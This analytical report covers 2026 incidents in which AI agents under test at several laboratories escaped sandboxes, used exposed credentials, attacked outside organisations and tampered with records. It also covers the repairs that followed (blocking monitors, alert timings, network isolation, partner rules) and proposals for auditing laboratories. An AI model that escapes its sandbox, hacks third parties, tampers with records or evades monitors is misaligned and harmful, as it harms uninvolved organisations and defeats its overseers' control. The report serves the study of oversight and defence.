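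Laboratories also relied on partners' work without checking it. An anonymous source told Axios that Irregular's test environments had internet access to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed about this (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). If the source is right, the cause was a misunderstanding and not just a wrong setting. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all used Irregular, so their incidents are not independent and may be closer to one mistake that all three customers failed to catch.

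### What changes when a model acts on its own

In most of the incidents without an AI-specific cause, someone deliberately took data. Vetting staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI would not have prevented the attacks by models on outsiders, because nobody there intended those attacks.

The cases also differ in who was harmed. Google and xAI had a strong reason to look for missing files because the files were their own. When a laboratory's model breaks into another company, that company bears much of the harm and may not know about it. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic could reach had noticed a break-in, so they might never have found out without Anthropic's search. Hugging Face did notice, but it could not tell whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI contacted it.

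A laboratory has unusually good evidence about its own models because it can record every action they take and much of the reasoning behind it. Some of OpenAI's agents and one of AISI's tampered with records, but Anthropic says that Claude never tried to conceal what it had done in the four incidents at Irregular. Most of the seven months that Anthropic took to find the January incident therefore passed before anyone looked at the records. AISI's staff were watching network traffic and noticed their own incident within days.

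Rare failures matter more in models than in people because laboratories run models so many times. In Anthropic's first review, a model attacked a real organisation in about one run in 23,500. An employer might reasonably ignore a risk that small in a single new recruit, but a laboratory that made 100,000 similar runs would expect about four attacks.

All the rows marked "Yes" have access as their main organisational cause. This is largely expected, since a model cannot harm outsiders unless it can reach them.

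### What the sample can support

The table contains only incidents that somebody found and made public, and this is much more likely for some types of incident than others. Suppose that models acting on their own caused 100 incidents at laboratories and people caused another 100. If laboratories published 60 of the model incidents, because they had complete records to search, and 20 of the others, models would account for three quarters of the known cases but only half of all incidents.

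The cluster of model incidents in 2026 has the same weakness. Models had become more capable, but Anthropic began its search only because OpenAI had disclosed the July intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI also found an earlier episode during its own investigation. On 26 May, agents in a separate training or testing job found six Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed, used them to create a repository there, and set up a program to relay their web traffic. OpenAI has found no connection between this episode and the July intrusion, but without that intrusion the public would probably never have heard about it.

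Companies that publish more also look worse. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from a single OpenAI blog post. The ratio mostly reflects how much each company wrote down, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

In September, Mills (2026) reported a much larger number in *Scoop*, an Axios report based on unnamed sources, which said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating "tens of thousands" of incidents. The sources counted cases in which a model did something that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as leaving a sandbox, setting up a message board or trying to avoid a monitor. The total includes failed attempts. Some incidents occurred in real use and others in tests, including tests designed to provoke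 bad behaviour, and most are not known to have caused harm.

Even a low rate of misbehaviour can produce such a total over enough test runs. According to Mills, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of runs of a test that it could not complete any other way. At that rate, 700,000 runs would produce more than 10,000 attempts, and Mills's sources said that companies make hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Nobody has published the number of runs behind the total, so readers cannot work out a rate of misbehaviour from it, let alone a rate of harm.

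The headline's phrase "security incidents" is too broad, because an agent that tries and fails to bypass an access control has shown a worrying disposition but has not gained unauthorised access to anything. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) describes the behaviour too narrowly, as something the companies facilitate for safety testing, which leaves out the cases from real use. Some recent cases were plainly security incidents. Mills mentions that OpenAI's agents posted 53 ChatGPT users' images online and breached an Australian government website.

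The known cases are good evidence of what can go wrong and how, since one well-documented case can establish that, but they are poor evidence of how often each cause operates or which laboratory is safest. They may also make missed warnings look more typical than they are, because heeding a warning often prevents the incident that would have brought the warning to public attention. OpenAI promised on 16 September to report misalignment, meaning behaviour by its models that goes against human intentions. Those reports would be more useful if they included near misses and the number of runs searched.

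### Repairs at OpenAI and Anthropic

Many of the repairs restrict access. OpenAI removed Artifactory, the shared service through which its agents had escaped, from the environment where they ran. It no longer lets high-risk jobs reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a controlled service that supplies saved web pages. Two separate sets of network controls now surround these jobs, so an agent that defeats one should still face the other. Anthropic cut live internet access for its internal evaluations in October, and The Tribune reports that it discontinued some public tests or moved them offline. The drawback is that a laboratory learns less about how a model behaves on the web if it never lets the model use it.

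Little public evidence shows how well the new barriers work. Anthropic's search of recent tests run inside its own sandbox software is mildly reassuring about the software, but less so about how people configure it. The search found no case in which a model had broken through to forbidden outside resources. It did find several wrong settings that models had used, though none of these led to a break-in elsewhere.

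OpenAI has widened its monitoring to address its failure to watch the tests. It now requires a monitor to read the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning. For its most capable models, the rule covers all tool use. The monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes after worrying activity comes to light. A severe alert must then be dismissed, or the work paused, within another 30 minutes.

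An agent might therefore run for about an hour before anyone is required to stop it. That would have been soon enough on 19 July, but faster agents would leave less time to respond. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to shut down the work automatically.

Anthropic has already gone further in its hacking tests. Its new monitor blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. If a laboratory made 100,000 runs a day and its monitor wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would have ten false alarms a day. Ending those ten runs would waste very little work, but pausing ten whole experiments would hold up a lot of it, and staff would soon be tempted to dismiss alerts. OpenAI limits this problem by pausing experiments only for severe alerts.

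In Anthropic's trials, the blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents at Irregular. The filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three main incidents, and the filters in its programming tool would have stopped two. These results suggest Anthropic could have prevented much of the harm with safeguards like those on its products. The results do not measure how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar attack, and Anthropic has not published how often the monitors interrupt harmless work.

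OpenAI's rules on authority address the process failures of May to July. Besides promising rules on reporting and restarts, OpenAI now lets responders who receive an alert end the experiment themselves. Following such rules can be expensive. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of this kind in August. In late September, after further disclosures, OpenAI paused training on its most capable models until it had more safeguards. It describes the cost and delay as significant but gives no figure. The September pause is evidence that managers were now willing to stop work and that the August repairs had not been enough.

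Anthropic's requirements for partners address the assumptions behind the Irregular incidents. Every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking must now agree to:

- close off the internet by default and verify this before every evaluation;
- have the model try to escape the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision;
- confirm that each task is solvable in principle;
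- tell the model what it may and may not do, for example by forbidding it to use the internet instead of stating that it has no access;
- monitor the model continuously and end any run that goes out of bounds.

The rule about wording is easy to follow and sensible, because an instruction still applies even if somebody leaves a connection open. Confirming that tasks are solvable is harder. A tester can plant a flaw and check that it works, but the most informative tests may use real programs with flaws that nobody yet knows how to exploit. Thorough checks also take time, and Irregular often had only two or three days to complete a set of tests. Anthropic has resumed outside testing under these terms, but has not said how it verifies that partners follow them.

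Anthropic's move of about 150 engineers was not a response to the July disclosures. It was part of a security drive that began in early April, when the company also paused most new product features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. The drive addressed staffing and priorities, and delayed products considerably, but it missed evaluations, especially outside ones. The extra staff could not fix weaknesses there because nobody had assigned them that work. The drive may still have protected other systems. Cathedral later spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success, though nobody knows whether it would have succeeded before April.

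Anthropic also tried to improve its models' dispositions by fixing their training. In April it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month, flagged more than 10 per cent of the exercises for problems such as rewarding cheating, and restored those only after repairs. To test the effects of such faults, it later trained a model on 80 exercises that models could cheat on. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. Before this training, the same model did not misbehave to the same degree. The comparison is strong evidence that faulty exercises can produce a dangerous disposition, but Anthropic does not regard them as the only cause of its incidents.

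### RAND's security levels

Before the 2026 incidents, discussions of laboratory security were mostly about the theft of model weights. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers a laboratory could probably stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, and SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies, and SL5 should withstand those agencies' top-priority operations.

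The laboratories' current security levels are uncertain. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading laboratories were between finishing SL2 and reaching a solid SL3, and that a few might be starting on SL4, but said that no public statement confirms this. According to the blog AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended protections from roughly SL2 to SL4, depending on a model's abilities. The blog objected that the recommendations were not binding. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a detailed standard for the highest level, in May.

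The incidents in the table cannot settle the question, because none is publicly known to have involved stolen weights. Ding was the kind of insider that SL3 is meant to stop, but he took documents, which Google had to share far more widely than weights. The levels also measure how well a laboratory keeps intruders away from something valuable. A laboratory could do that well and still let a model under test attack somebody else, as Anthropic did when it ran tests on a partner's computers, which had no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems.

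### Auditing organisations as well as models

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that existing checks on AI companies covered their management and organisational controls. Outside testers mostly examined particular models. The paper proposes an internal audit team that reports to the board and examines the models, the systems around them, and how the company makes decisions. It points out that findings about who can stop a release stay useful for longer than findings about a model, which quickly go out of date, and cost less to obtain.

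*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent auditors with access to confidential records and staff, and describes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. The next, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, gives auditors more confidential information and a view of the whole organisation. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

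In such an audit, auditors could have asked OpenAI in June which tests its monitors covered. They could also have staged an alert and timed how long staff took to stop a run, which would have revealed more than reading the company's incident plan. But an annual inspection would not have examined the decision to restart the tests on 7 July, because OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed within two days. Brundage and colleagues accept that findings go out of date, and recommend periodic audits together with continuous checks and reviews after serious incidents.

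Auditors can fail too. Gomez and colleagues cite Irregular's work as an example of the outside checks that laboratories already used, but several of the incidents later happened in Irregular's tests. Some contributors to the auditing proposal work for METR and Apollo Research, which already assess AI models and might gain work from the proposal. A laboratory that chooses and pays its auditor can also look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing financial ties, standardising contracts and creating a body to supervise the auditors.

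The United States has lost a public body that investigated whole organisations. According to Mother Jones, the Trump administration cut the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025, less than a year after the board published its review of Microsoft. The board interviewed Microsoft's rivals, but an auditor hired by one laboratory would find it much harder to interview that laboratory's rivals.
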